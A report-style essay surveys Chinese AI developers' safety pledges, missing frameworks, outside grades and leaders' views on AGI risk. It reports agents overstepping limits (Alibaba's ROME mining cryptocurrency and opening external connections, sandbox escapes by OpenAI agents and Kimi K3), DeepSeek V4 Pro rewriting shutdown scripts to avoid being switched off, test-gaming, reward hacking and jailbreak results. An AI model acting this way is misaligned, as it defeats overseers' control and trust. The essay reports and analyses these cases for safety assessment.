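Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have all signed a Chinese industry pledge to test their models before release and to tell the public about the risks. Tencent has since announced the results of its own tests for biological and cyber risk, though without figures. The other three do not seem to have published any such results. None of the four appears to have a public frontier safety framework. Alibaba is the only one of them covered by the best-known outside grading of AI companies' safety work, and it got a D-minus in July 2026.

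### The Chinese commitments of 2024 and 2025

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of companies and research bodies, launched the pledge in December 2024. China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has the text and the names of the first 17 signatories. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are among them, as are the startups DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, but Moonshot is not. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. This may only be how ByteDance usually joins business alliances, but it leaves open whether the team that trains its models has promised anything.

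Signatories make six promises. They will name a person responsible for AI safety, set up a team to assess risks, and define "realistic safety risk baselines". They will have red teams test each model before releasing or updating it. They will also disclose how they manage safety and document each model's abilities, limits and potential risks. The other promises concern data security, infrastructure security and research on frontier risks.

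The promise to test could have been the most useful, but it emphasizes general performance over dangerous abilities. For large models, signatories give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise by checking that its model gives sound medical and legal advice, without testing whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen. Loss of control comes up only under research, where signatories promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots and to share their findings.

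In July 2025 a group of Chinese institutes led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, launched an expanded version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) printed it in Chinese and English. Signatories of the new version also promise to cooperate internationally, to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields, and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings. These promises are much closer to the concerns about weapons and cyberattacks, although the text mentions neither.

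The new version of the pledge also drops the sentence about uncontrollable elements in agents and adds nothing about loss of control in its place. Two months later, the internet regulator's governance framework described loss of control in sharper terms than before, so the industry pledge and the official guidance moved in opposite directions. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter clause. It is unclear who has signed the new version, because IT之家 did not list the signatories. CAICT said it would work with them on disclosure, testing and verification.

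Neither version includes a penalty or a threshold that would stop a release. The pledge still carries some weight because CAICT, which is behind it, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and because an earlier AIIA pledge supplied the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were vice-chairs of the alliance's council when it drafted the earlier pledge, according to New America's *Translation*. The three companies therefore have reason to treat an AIIA text as early notice of regulation, and they probably have some say in what goes into it.

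The four also signed a narrower pact together in July 2026, with ByteDance again signing through its cloud unit. The pact covers how AI agents collect, process and use personal data, and 27 other companies were among the first to join, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). It does not seem to address agents doing things nobody asked for.

### Seoul and the missing frameworks

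Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, accepted stricter terms, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to a summary by MLex (2025), each developer commits to publish a safety framework, say at what point a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below that point.

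Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. The startups MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. The official list, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had not changed again by June 2026. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have not signed.

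Singer found the Chinese and Seoul texts strikingly similar on red teams, openness and internal organisation, sometimes word for word. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure and, unlike the Seoul text, has a line on open-source releases. But it has no red lines, which are central to the Seoul text. Singer suggested that Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and might have found red lines too restrictive so soon after its crackdown on technology companies. That may explain why the drafters left them out, but it does not explain why no signatory has set its own, though the pledge does not prevent it.

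However, signing at Seoul has been a poor guide to what a company does. Zhipu promised a safety framework in May 2024 but had not published one by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba, which had made no such promise, had not published one either, nor had DeepSeek.

The Future of Life Institute did not assess Baidu, Tencent or ByteDance, and none of them seems to have published a safety framework by the end of November 2026. ByteDance may be the closest, since its new safety department is to start with written rules for how models behave, though a safety framework binds the company rather than its models.

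The institute's reviewers found that the American frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a red line. The reviewers could identify these retreats because the companies had written down what they would do. Tencent says it has red lines but has not said where they are, so it could move them without anyone outside noticing.

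### What the companies report about their own models

Tencent has reported the most. When it released Hy4 on 4 November 2026, it said its security specialists had found no sign that the model posed higher risks in helping users break into software or get around security protections. It also said Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier, according to Reuters. UA.News, relaying the Turkish agency Anadolu, reported in *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse* that Hy4 knows a good deal of biology but is weaker than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments.

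The distinction between knowing biology and designing experiments is sensible. Textbook knowledge is widely available, while somebody trying to make a pathogen is more likely to get stuck in the laboratory, where a model that can plan the next experiment would be more help. But Tencent's announcement, as the press reported it, contained no scores. Tencent also did not say whether "higher risks" meant higher than its previous model, rival open models or an internet search.

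Tencent does seem to have thresholds of some kind. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Tencent said Hy4's biological abilities are well below "high-risk thresholds". It also reports a warning from Yao Shunyu that AI would soon reach a critical point in biology, which could speed up drug discovery but also create risks of bioweapons and new pandemics. He had not mentioned such dangers in his June talk with Dowson Tong. Tencent promised to publish a system card with its safety evaluations alongside the model's weights. A useful card would give the thresholds, the scores and the test conditions, especially whether the testers had first removed the model's refusals.

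It would also need to cover what happens when somebody adds back the hacking knowledge that Tencent left out. The training data still included finding and fixing software flaws. Finding a flaw is also the first step in an attack, and a model that programs well may be able to work out much of the rest. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on public hacking material. This takes more work than removing refusals, so leaving this knowledge out of the original training probably helps, but only a test on a retrained copy would show how much.

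The Future of Life Institute's findings are the best guide to what Alibaba has disclosed about Qwen. The institute collected model cards, research papers and other public evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its reviewers gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks and self-replication, but praised it for being more open than its peers about "misalignment propensity", meaning how readily a model acts against what people intend. So Alibaba had published something relevant to loss of control, though apparently not tests of whether Qwen could do serious harm in the wrong hands. It has since released newer models, including Qwen4 Max, which the blogger Zvi listed among new models in *AI #195* in November 2026. It is unclear whether Alibaba tested Qwen4 Max for biological or cyber risk.

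No comparable results seem to be public for Baidu's ERNIE or ByteDance's Seed models. The gap is more serious for Baidu, which has published the weights of two ERNIE 5.5 models, one of which was probably never trained to refuse requests. ByteDance created its safety department only in October, so the lack of results a month or two later is not surprising.

### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's published safety work is strongest on content safety. In autumn 2025 the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of small models built only to classify whether text is safe. A company can use one to check users' prompts and its chatbot's answers. The models come in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and cover 119 languages and dialects.

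Most safety filters label text as either safe or unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, controversial, for text whose acceptability depends on the setting. Operators can choose whether to treat controversial text as safe or unsafe, so a children's app and a crime novelist's assistant can use the same filter. Qwen3Guard also labels the kind of harm, with categories such as violence, crime, sexual content, self-harm, personal data and politically sensitive topics. One version checks the complete text, and another checks each token as the chatbot produces it and can stop an answer partway through.

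In its technical report, the Qwen team said that Qwen3Guard matched or beat the best existing filters on English, Chinese and multilingual tests. The usual score for this is F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, with recall *R*, the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags:

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A filter with a high F1 on a test set can score much lower in use, because test sets contain far more unsafe text than real traffic does. For example, a hypothetical filter might catch 90% of unsafe requests and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. If half of the test set is unsafe, its precision (*P*) is about 99% and its F1 about 0.94. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, *P* falls to about 8% and F1 to 0.15, because the filter flags about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one. An operator annoyed by so many false alarms will probably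 loosen the filter.

Qwen3Guard can stop some frontier misuse, since it would flag a plain request for help with a weapon or a break-in as violence or crime. But it classifies text and does not measure what Qwen can do, and people who download Qwen do not have to install it.

### Agents that left their tasks

Alibaba has also published one of the clearest accounts of an AI agent doing something nobody asked for, in a paper posted around the end of 2025 on an experimental agent called ROME. Researchers were training ROME by rewarding it for completing tasks in which it could run code and use tools when Alibaba Cloud's firewall began raising alarms about the training servers. They first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, then compared the times of the alarms with the training records and found that the agent was the cause. Without being instructed to do either, it had opened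 a connection to a computer outside the company and used some of the processors reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency.

The researchers considered this a side effect of training an agent that was free to use tools, so they tightened the environment and added training on safe behaviour. The agent need not have wanted money or freedom, since training reinforces whatever actions precede success, and an agent that tries many actions will keep some odd ones. Still, it was a small loss of control, because for a while Alibaba's engineers did not know what their system was doing. The account is the researchers' own, and outsiders cannot tell how often the behaviour occurred.

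The alarm came from ordinary network security, which the AIIA pledge covers in its promise to monitor infrastructure. The agent's training had not prevented the behaviour. This supports keeping checks outside the model, particularly at a company that had a model improve itself less than a year later. Alibaba also deserves credit because its researchers published the episode, since sharing findings about uncontrollable agents was one of the promises made in 2024.

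In October 2026, Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. According to Reuters, Tencent replied that the activity did not come from its Hunyuan models, that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination, and that it would strengthen its monitoring and its controls on agents' internet access.

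Tencent's first point matters less than it may seem, because Tencent ran the agents and decided what they could reach, whoever built the models. Both companies' agents misbehaved during training or testing, before any customer had used them, so a policy that starts at release would not have covered either case. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also being tested, and by October Tencent had had three months to learn from that attack.

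### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it isn't neutral on the subject. For its index, it gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and sends it to independent experts (seven in 2026), who grade each company from A to F in the domains they know. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the domain grades.

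Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, a D-minus, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. It had scored 0.98 in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Zhipu fell from 1.12 to 0.88, also a D-minus, and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47, an F. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, a C-plus. The institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use since the previous edition, which may account for some of the decline.

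Alibaba's grades ranged from C-minus to F. Its C-minus was for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, watermarks and privacy. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better in this domain, and Meta got a D-minus. Alibaba got a D for sharing information, D-minuses for governance and safety frameworks, and Fs for risk assessment and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Alibaba thus does fairly well only where Chinese law makes demands. The reviewers likewise wrote that its rating largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership".

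The grades rest mainly on public information, which is the most serious objection to the method. The institute admits that a company that tests its models thoroughly and says nothing will get the same grade as one that does no testing. The institute also cannot verify what companies claim. Relying on public information probably hurts Chinese companies more, because American companies are used to publishing voluntarily. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese rules in each domain, and one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

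Some indicators also give companies credit for signing the Seoul commitments, signing the European Union's code of practice, endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, and answering the institute's own questionnaire. Zhipu answered the questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company could reasonably decline to do all four and still be careful about safety. The experts' main recommendations for Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek are identical word for word, so readers can learn little from them about how the three differ.

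Alibaba's overall grade would be low even without the existential risk domain, a particular interest of the institute. Its average would rise to 1.04 at most, which is a D. The 0.01 gap between Alibaba and Zhipu is too small to mean anything when a handful of people set the grades.

The institute chose companies mainly by their position on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though its model had dropped out of the top ten. It left out Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, but their omission is not evidence about their safety. The evidence stops in early June, before Alibaba's self-improvement runs, Seed's new department and Hy4.

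### What outside tests have found

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model in 2026 was of V4 Pro, made by the startup DeepSeek. DeepSeek commissioned the test from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, whose *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 26 November. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance, and Concordia says the company could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia tested the model with and without guardrails (extra filters around it) and compared it with DeepSeek's previous version, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

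V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biological tests and might help with laboratory problems. It had limited ability to copy or improve itself.

Its behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. Without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases. Guardrails cut this to 12%. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk.

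Concordia urged caution about the shutdown result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. This could bias the figure either way, since the model might behave better than usual under observation or treat the exercise as a puzzle in which staying switched on is the answer. The testers also saw the model look for shortcuts, such as searching for the answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment.

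Concordia tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's online interface, so the testers could use prompts to try to get past the model's refusals but did not retrain it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do both, so the results under attack are probably a minimum for what a determined user could get out of the model. This gap in the test matters for every company that publishes weights.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Qwen, Hunyuan, ERNIE or a Seed model, and Concordia did not include any of them in its comparison. Concordia also runs the first third-party platform in China that monitors frontier models for misuse and loss-of-control risks. Tencent's own staff ran the tests reported for Hy4 in November, so those results are not independent evidence. DeepSeek published a report with some unflattering figures and has carried on doing business, which makes it harder for the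 larger Chinese companies to argue that disclosure would do them too much harm.

State institutes also test models. Singer and colleagues named CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. All three belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China among the world's AI safety institutes but, unlike its British and American counterparts, does not test models itself. The three institutes do not appear to have published dangerous-capability results that show whether any of the four companies' models are safe. Chinese researchers have drafted the kind of thresholds that the companies lack, with red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings, and the companies could build on these.

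The American startup Gray Swan launched a tracker of AI agents' behaviour in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while open models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, did so in 62.8%, so openness alone does not explain high rates. The article mentions no model from the four companies. Reward hacking would be especially worth measuring in Qwen, because Alibaba's self-improvement runs kept whatever raised the score.

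### The record, company by company

"Not found" in the table means no public record is known, but a company may have done the work in private. The dangerous-capability tests column covers only tests for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risk that a company ran on its own models and reported.

| Company | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments | Public frontier safety framework | Own dangerous-capability tests | Outside grades and tests |
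|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Signed | Not signed | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Alibaba | Signed | Not signed | None by July 2026 | Not found | D-minus, Future of Life Institute |
| Tencent | Signed | Not signed | Not found | Cyber and biological, for Hy4; no scores in launch reports | Not found |
| ByteDance | Signed through Volcano Engine | Not signed | Not found | Not found | Not found; says it will seek independent testing |
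| DeepSeek | Signed | Not signed | None by July 2026 | Not found | F, Future of Life Institute; five risk areas, Concordia AI |
| Moonshot | Not among first signatories | Not signed | Not found | Not found; limited its newest model's cyber abilities in October 2026 | Among the worst on reward hacking, iAfrica |
| Zhipu | Signed | Signed May 2024 | None by July 2026 | Not found | D-minus, Future of Life Institute; among the worst on reward hacking, iAfrica |
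| MiniMax | Signed | Signed February 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found |

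## How the startups differ: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax depend on building models, so their founders usually explain what the models are for when they speak publicly. These startups began talking about AGI earlier than the large companies did and have said more about it. DeepSeek's founder named AGI as his goal in 2023, two years before Eddie Wu presented Alibaba's roadmap. The startups vary as much as the large companies do in what they say about AI's dangers.

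### DeepSeek: AGI as the goal, jobs as the worry

Liang Wenfeng made his money with High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades by computer, and DeepSeek grew out of the fund's AI research in 2023. He has given two long interviews, both to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. In May 2023 he said that he was aiming for AGI, that language models were probably a necessary step towards it, and that his main motive was curiosity about the limits of AI. He had no plans for applications or quick revenue. Few investors would have accepted that, but he didn't need them because his fund was profitable.

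DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at first favoured openness because he wanted even the maker of a small app to be able to use large models cheaply, so that a few companies could not monopolise the technology. In July 2024 he gave a more strategic reason. Keeping a disruptive technology closed protects its owner only for a while, he said, and OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought a company's lasting advantage was a team that had learned to innovate. Publishing also earned DeepSeek respect, which helped it to hire, and he promised that it would not close its models later. That year Robin Li was telling Baidu's staff the opposite, but DeepSeek's success later changed his mind.

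Liang also said that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but that it would happen within our lifetimes. Counted from 2024, that means 2026, 2029 or 2034. Li's estimate from the same year runs from 2034 to 2054, so the two ranges overlap only at 2034. They may also have been predicting different things, since Li meant AI that is smarter than humans and Liang offered no definition. In the interviews, Liang talked mostly about research, money and talent, and said little about what AGI might do to people.

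Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, represented the company at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025. DeepSeek seldom sends anyone to conferences. According to Reuters, Chen said he was very positive about AI but took a negative view of its impact on society. He said AI would help people at first, but might be good enough to take over some of their jobs in five to ten years and could take over the rest within ten to twenty, which would be a huge challenge for society. He said technology companies would then have to act as defenders.

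Eddie Wu, speaking at the same conference on the same day, said that ASI was still far in the future and that AI should be inclusive. Chen was much more specific. He gave dates and a scale, which Pony Ma's warning of "huge pain" lacked, and he said the companies had a duty. If AI can do all the work that humans do by 2035 to 2045, it will have met most definitions of AGI, so Chen's timetable amounts to an AGI forecast later than Liang's.

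Chen's warning was about jobs, and the reports of it do not mention loss of control. It is also unclear what a defender would do. DeepSeek could publish figures on the kinds of work its models replace, or help to pay for retraining workers. But it could not recall the models it has already released if job losses came too quickly.

### The rival DeepSeek named in 2026

DeepSeek missed the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 because its people were busy finishing a new model, according to a note in ChinaTalk's translation. It did return to Wuzhen, where the research engineer Gao Xi joined a panel on open-source AI on 3 November 2026. He said the reason DeepSeek gives away work that took so much effort is simply AGI. He argued that an AI company's real competitor is time, not other model developers, and that companies building technical barriers against each other may hold back the whole industry.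 He therefore thought a developer that finds a cheaper architecture or a better training method should publish it quickly, so that others can test and use it. It did not matter much to him which company reached AGI first, as long as it came early and benefited more people. 聯合新聞網's *AI開源助攻AGI發展？* (2026) has the fullest account.

Gao's argument for opening models differs from the large companies' reasons. Baidu opens models to get people to try them, and Alibaba hopes to rent computing power to Qwen users. Gao's argument would hold even if DeepSeek never earned anything from its models, and DeepSeek can afford to hold that view because its parent is a hedge fund.

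But Gao's argument is mostly about methods, which a developer can share by publishing a paper. Publishing weights does speed up testing, because a researcher with few chips cannot train a large model to check whether a new architecture works, but a small model would do for much of that work. Lin Junyang, who led Qwen until March 2026, told the AGI-Next summit how Alibaba came to release a model with only 1.8 billion parameters. He had thought it nearly useless until a younger colleague pointed out that master's and doctoral students could not afford to experiment on the larger one, and that this one might help them graduate. Gao's reasoning strongly supports publishing papers and small models, but gives less support to publishing the weights of the strongest model, the one release that would be dangerous to get wrong.

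Gao did not mention, at least in this account, that treating time as the rival also makes every week spent checking a model for dangerous abilities a week lost. If Chen was right about jobs, reaching AGI sooner would also bring the job losses forward and leave society less time to prepare. The two men, who work for the same company and spoke a year apart at the same conference, may simply disagree.

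On Gao's panel, John Higgins, who heads an international association for AI governance, said that open models were not inherently less safe than closed ones, but that hospitals, airlines, railways and carmakers could not rely on the goodwill of volunteer developers. He wanted shared tests and certification that different countries would trust. DeepSeek took a step in that direction three weeks later, when Concordia AI published the risk assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. DeepSeek's leaders have said very little about frontier risk, but the company has let outsiders publish more about its model's dangers than any of the incumbents has.

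### Moonshot: whether to go on

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in April 2023, after ten years of research on language processing. The company makes the Kimi models and has about 300 research and engineering staff, more than half of them born after 1990, according to Science and Technology Daily's *月之暗面* (2026). In an early interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Yang said he wanted to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with ByteDance's approach to business.

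His best-known statement on the dangers of AI comes from the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026. Near the end of a technical speech, he recounted a conversation with Kimi. He said everyone was now working on AGI or ASI, which might lead to a future in which people and AI explore the universe together but might also threaten humanity, and he asked whether development should continue.

The answer he reported was yes, on the grounds that AI is more than an ordinary tool and could raise the limits of human civilisation by helping to cure cancers, solve energy problems and design better social institutions. Giving up on AI would mean giving up those benefits. According to the answer, every technological breakthrough brings risks, people may manage these ones well along the way, and "we cannot stagnate out of fear". The transcript, in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage*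 (2026), reads like machine translation and leaves it unclear where Kimi's answer ends and Yang's own begins. The sentence "my answer is that I would still choose to continue" could be either's. Yang plainly agreed with the answer, however. He called it very enlightening and said he hoped to keep improving Kimi up to "K100" over the next ten to twenty years.

Kimi's opinion is weak evidence on whether Moonshot should keep building it. Earlier in the same speech, Yang said that building a model means creating a worldview, in which the developer decides what is good and what values the AI should pursue. By his account, Moonshot did much to shape Kimi's opinion.

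Yang's argument resembles Robin Li's claim that stagnation is the greatest danger, and it too leaves out the option of going more slowly. Unlike Li, Yang has conceded that the technology might threaten humanity as a whole. That is to his credit, but it gives him more to justify. The usual justification is that somebody else will build AGI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to do it. Yang doesn't seem to have used that argument, which would have required him to say what Moonshot does more carefully than others.

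In March, Yang gave a keynote on openness at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology conference in Beijing. He said that building large models means turning more energy into intelligence, and that developers compete on how efficiently they do it (李, 2026, *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案*). He also challenged three methods the industry had used for about ten years, including Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. In January he had said that Moonshot's alternative, based on the Muon method, reached the same result with half the data.

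Openness matters here because other people have to adopt a new method before it can replace an old standard. Yang said in January that he hoped Chinese models would gradually come to set the standards. This national and technical ambition differs a little from DeepSeek's hurry to reach AGI, though the title of the March speech promised that open-source AI would speed up the exploration of the limits of intelligence. If Moonshot's efficiency gains are as large as he says, they also weaken the assumption that a chip shortage will keep Chinese developers well behind.

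Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The Straits Times reported that the model got past a test sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August. In October, Moonshot limited the cyber abilities of its newest model, which is the closest the company has come to taking a practical precaution.

In a clip that circulated on 29 November, Yang called AI an amplifier of human civilisation and a huge lever. Asked whether it might destroy that civilisation, he replied that one could not say the risk did not exist, which matches what he said in January. Nice科技AI's *杨植麟称AI是文明放大器，风险不能说不存在* (2026) is only a caption to the video, which breaks off after this reply, and the interview may be older than the clip. The amplifier comparison covers misuse, because an amplifier makes its user's good and bad intentions more powerful, but like Eddie Wu's comparison with electricity it leaves out an AI with goals of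 its own.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, founded Zhipu in 2019 based on research at the university. On 11 July 2026 he told staff in an internal letter that the company would pursue AGI over the next two years instead of quick commercial returns. He called the plan "Touch High", with the slogan "Anything short of the summit is failure", according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*.

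Zhipu's Touch High plan has four parts. The first is long tasks, and the second is a society of thousands of specialised agents that debate, review each other's code and allocate resources on their own. The third is "fully self-training", in which Zhipu would build a synthetic data factory, have AIs learn by competing against each other, and let the system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox. The fourth is "extreme safety governance". Tang said he most wanted to emphasise this part because constraints must grow firmer as a system becomes more capable, according to 星岛头条's *智谱内部信揭Touch High战略 直指AGI是下一个高地 「不登顶，就是失败」* (2026). TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) adds that Tang named mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its decisions, as a main direction for safety research. ByteDance's Seed Edge once listed similar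 work as a way to train better models.

The sandbox is the only specific safeguard in the published accounts of Zhipu's self-training plan. OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face within days of Tang's letter. A system that can rewrite its own code is likely to get better at finding weaknesses in its sandbox, so Zhipu would need to retest it after each round of improvement.

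Tang returned to the subject in the autumn, when he described recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that could transform research but would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li's (2026) DIGITIMES report, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. Six weeks earlier, Eddie Wu had called self-improvement the route to ASI without naming any such risk. Zhipu promised a safety framework at Seoul but still has not published one, so Tang's emphasis on safety does not yet bind the company.

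His own research programme shows why he might worry. At AGI-Next he hoped for machines that define their own rewards and training tasks, explain their own actions, and perhaps one day become conscious. He also asked how a group of agents should coordinate its goals. He raised this as a research question, but it is also a safety question, because the group's goals may differ from those of the people who set it up.

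MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, was among the first doctoral students in China to focus on deep learning. In a 2025 keynote, "Everyone's AI" (MiniMax, 2025), he asked what role AI should play in people's lives and how it could serve everyone. MiniMax is also working on models that improve themselves. In March 2026 it said its M2.7 model had taken part in its own development. According to the company, the model spent more than a hundred rounds changing the code around it, testing the result, and keeping or dropping each change. This loop is more limited than the one Tang wants because it changes the tools around the model, not the model itself. Yan does not seem to have said publicly how such a loop might go wrong.

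### The eight companies on five points

"None found" in the table means that no public statement is known.

| Company | Stated goal | Date for AGI | Loss of control or a threat to humanity | Reason for open release | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Useful applications, and ERNIE back in the top tier | 10 to 30 years (Li, 2024) | None found | Adoption | Founder |
| Alibaba | ASI | None; ASI "far in the future" (Wu, 2025) | Not by Wu; Lin Junyang warned of harmful actions by AI | To make Qwen the Android of AI; faster innovation | Chief executive, Qwen leads |
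| Tencent | A long-term organisation for AGI | "Near", no year (Ma, 2026) | Human control in the 2018 principles; Yao on bioweapons | None found | Founder, chief scientist, reports |
| ByteDance | General intelligence | None found | Agents only, since October 2026 | Strongest models closed | Web pages, job notices, leaks |
| DeepSeek | AGI | 2, 5 or 10 years (Liang, 2024) | None found from its leaders | To reach AGI sooner | Founder until 2024, then researchers |
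| Moonshot | AGI or ASI | None found | "A threat to humanity" (Yang, 2026) | To set standards and explore the limits of intelligence | Founder |
| Zhipu | AGI | None found | Risks to human oversight (Tang, 2026) | None found beyond access for all | Founder and scientist |
| MiniMax | AI for everyone | None found | None found | To let developers learn from its methods | Founder, platform head |

The groups differ most clearly in who speaks. At the startups, the speaker is usually a founder with a research background who discusses AGI and how to train for it in the same speech. Tencent and ByteDance rely more on documents. A company is easier to hold to a document than to a speech, but the documents rarely contain anything definite. DeepSeek has moved away from the startup pattern, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, does not seem to have given another interview on these subjects since July 2024,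 and two researchers have spoken in his place.

Neither stated goals nor forecast dates separate the startups from the incumbents. Alibaba's goal is the most ambitious of the eight, and MiniMax's slogan would suit Baidu. The two most definite dates both come from 2024, one from an incumbent and one from a startup, and neither man appears to have updated his. In 2019 Tang gave Alibaba a one-page plan for the next thirty years called "AGI-Next30", but it was more a programme of work than a forecast.

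The reasons for opening models overlap too. On Gao's panel in Wuzhen, Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba said that open models speed up innovation and let more people take part. He mentioned academics who can experiment on small models, speakers of minor languages, and companies that want to keep their data on their own machines. Apart from the last point, his reasons were much like Gao's. Qwen had released more than 460 models by then, and users had downloaded them over four billion times. Feng Wen of MiniMax said that developers should share their experiments and tools as well as their models.

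The division between startups and incumbents is weakest on risk. Zhipu's founder has named a danger to human oversight, while DeepSeek's has not. Among the incumbents, the clearest warning about AI agents came from Lin Junyang while he still led Alibaba's Qwen. On the AGI-Next panel, he imagined an AI that acts on its own in response to its environment. He said such an AI raised the problem of behavioural safety, which he considered a greater risk than content safety. He worried less about a model saying the wrong thing than about one doing the wrong thing, such as throwing a bomb into a conference hall. He compared the developer's task to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. He still thought self-learning AI was a critical next step, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). Lin left Alibaba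 two months later, and the company's account of its self-improvement runs in September did not use his distinction between behavioural and content safety.

On the same panel, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that self-learning was already happening gradually and that AI was starting to help write the code it needs to run. He thought the bottleneck was imagination, because nobody had decided what a self-learning system should be able to do. These remarks clarify Tencent's view of self-improvement slightly more than his later ones do, but he did not discuss its dangers in either.

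Doubts about pursuing AGI have also come from an incumbent, Tencent. Tencent Research Institute's *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start* describes a race that all of humanity is being pushed to run and should not be running. The researcher Zilan Qian, who translated the article without the author's permission, thought its optimistic passages on education read like a product pitch. The article has had no visible effect on Yao's plans.

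### Why the differences exist

Caution about regulators may lead large companies to say less than startups about AI escaping human control, but it is probably not the main reason. A company with hundreds of millions of users depends on regulators' goodwill in every part of its business, yet some of the companies with the most to lose have been outspoken. Regulators halted the listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant in 2020, and Alibaba's chief executive now speaks of ASI more freely than any startup founder. Pony Ma, who runs one of the largest consumer businesses in China, gave one of the bluntest warnings.

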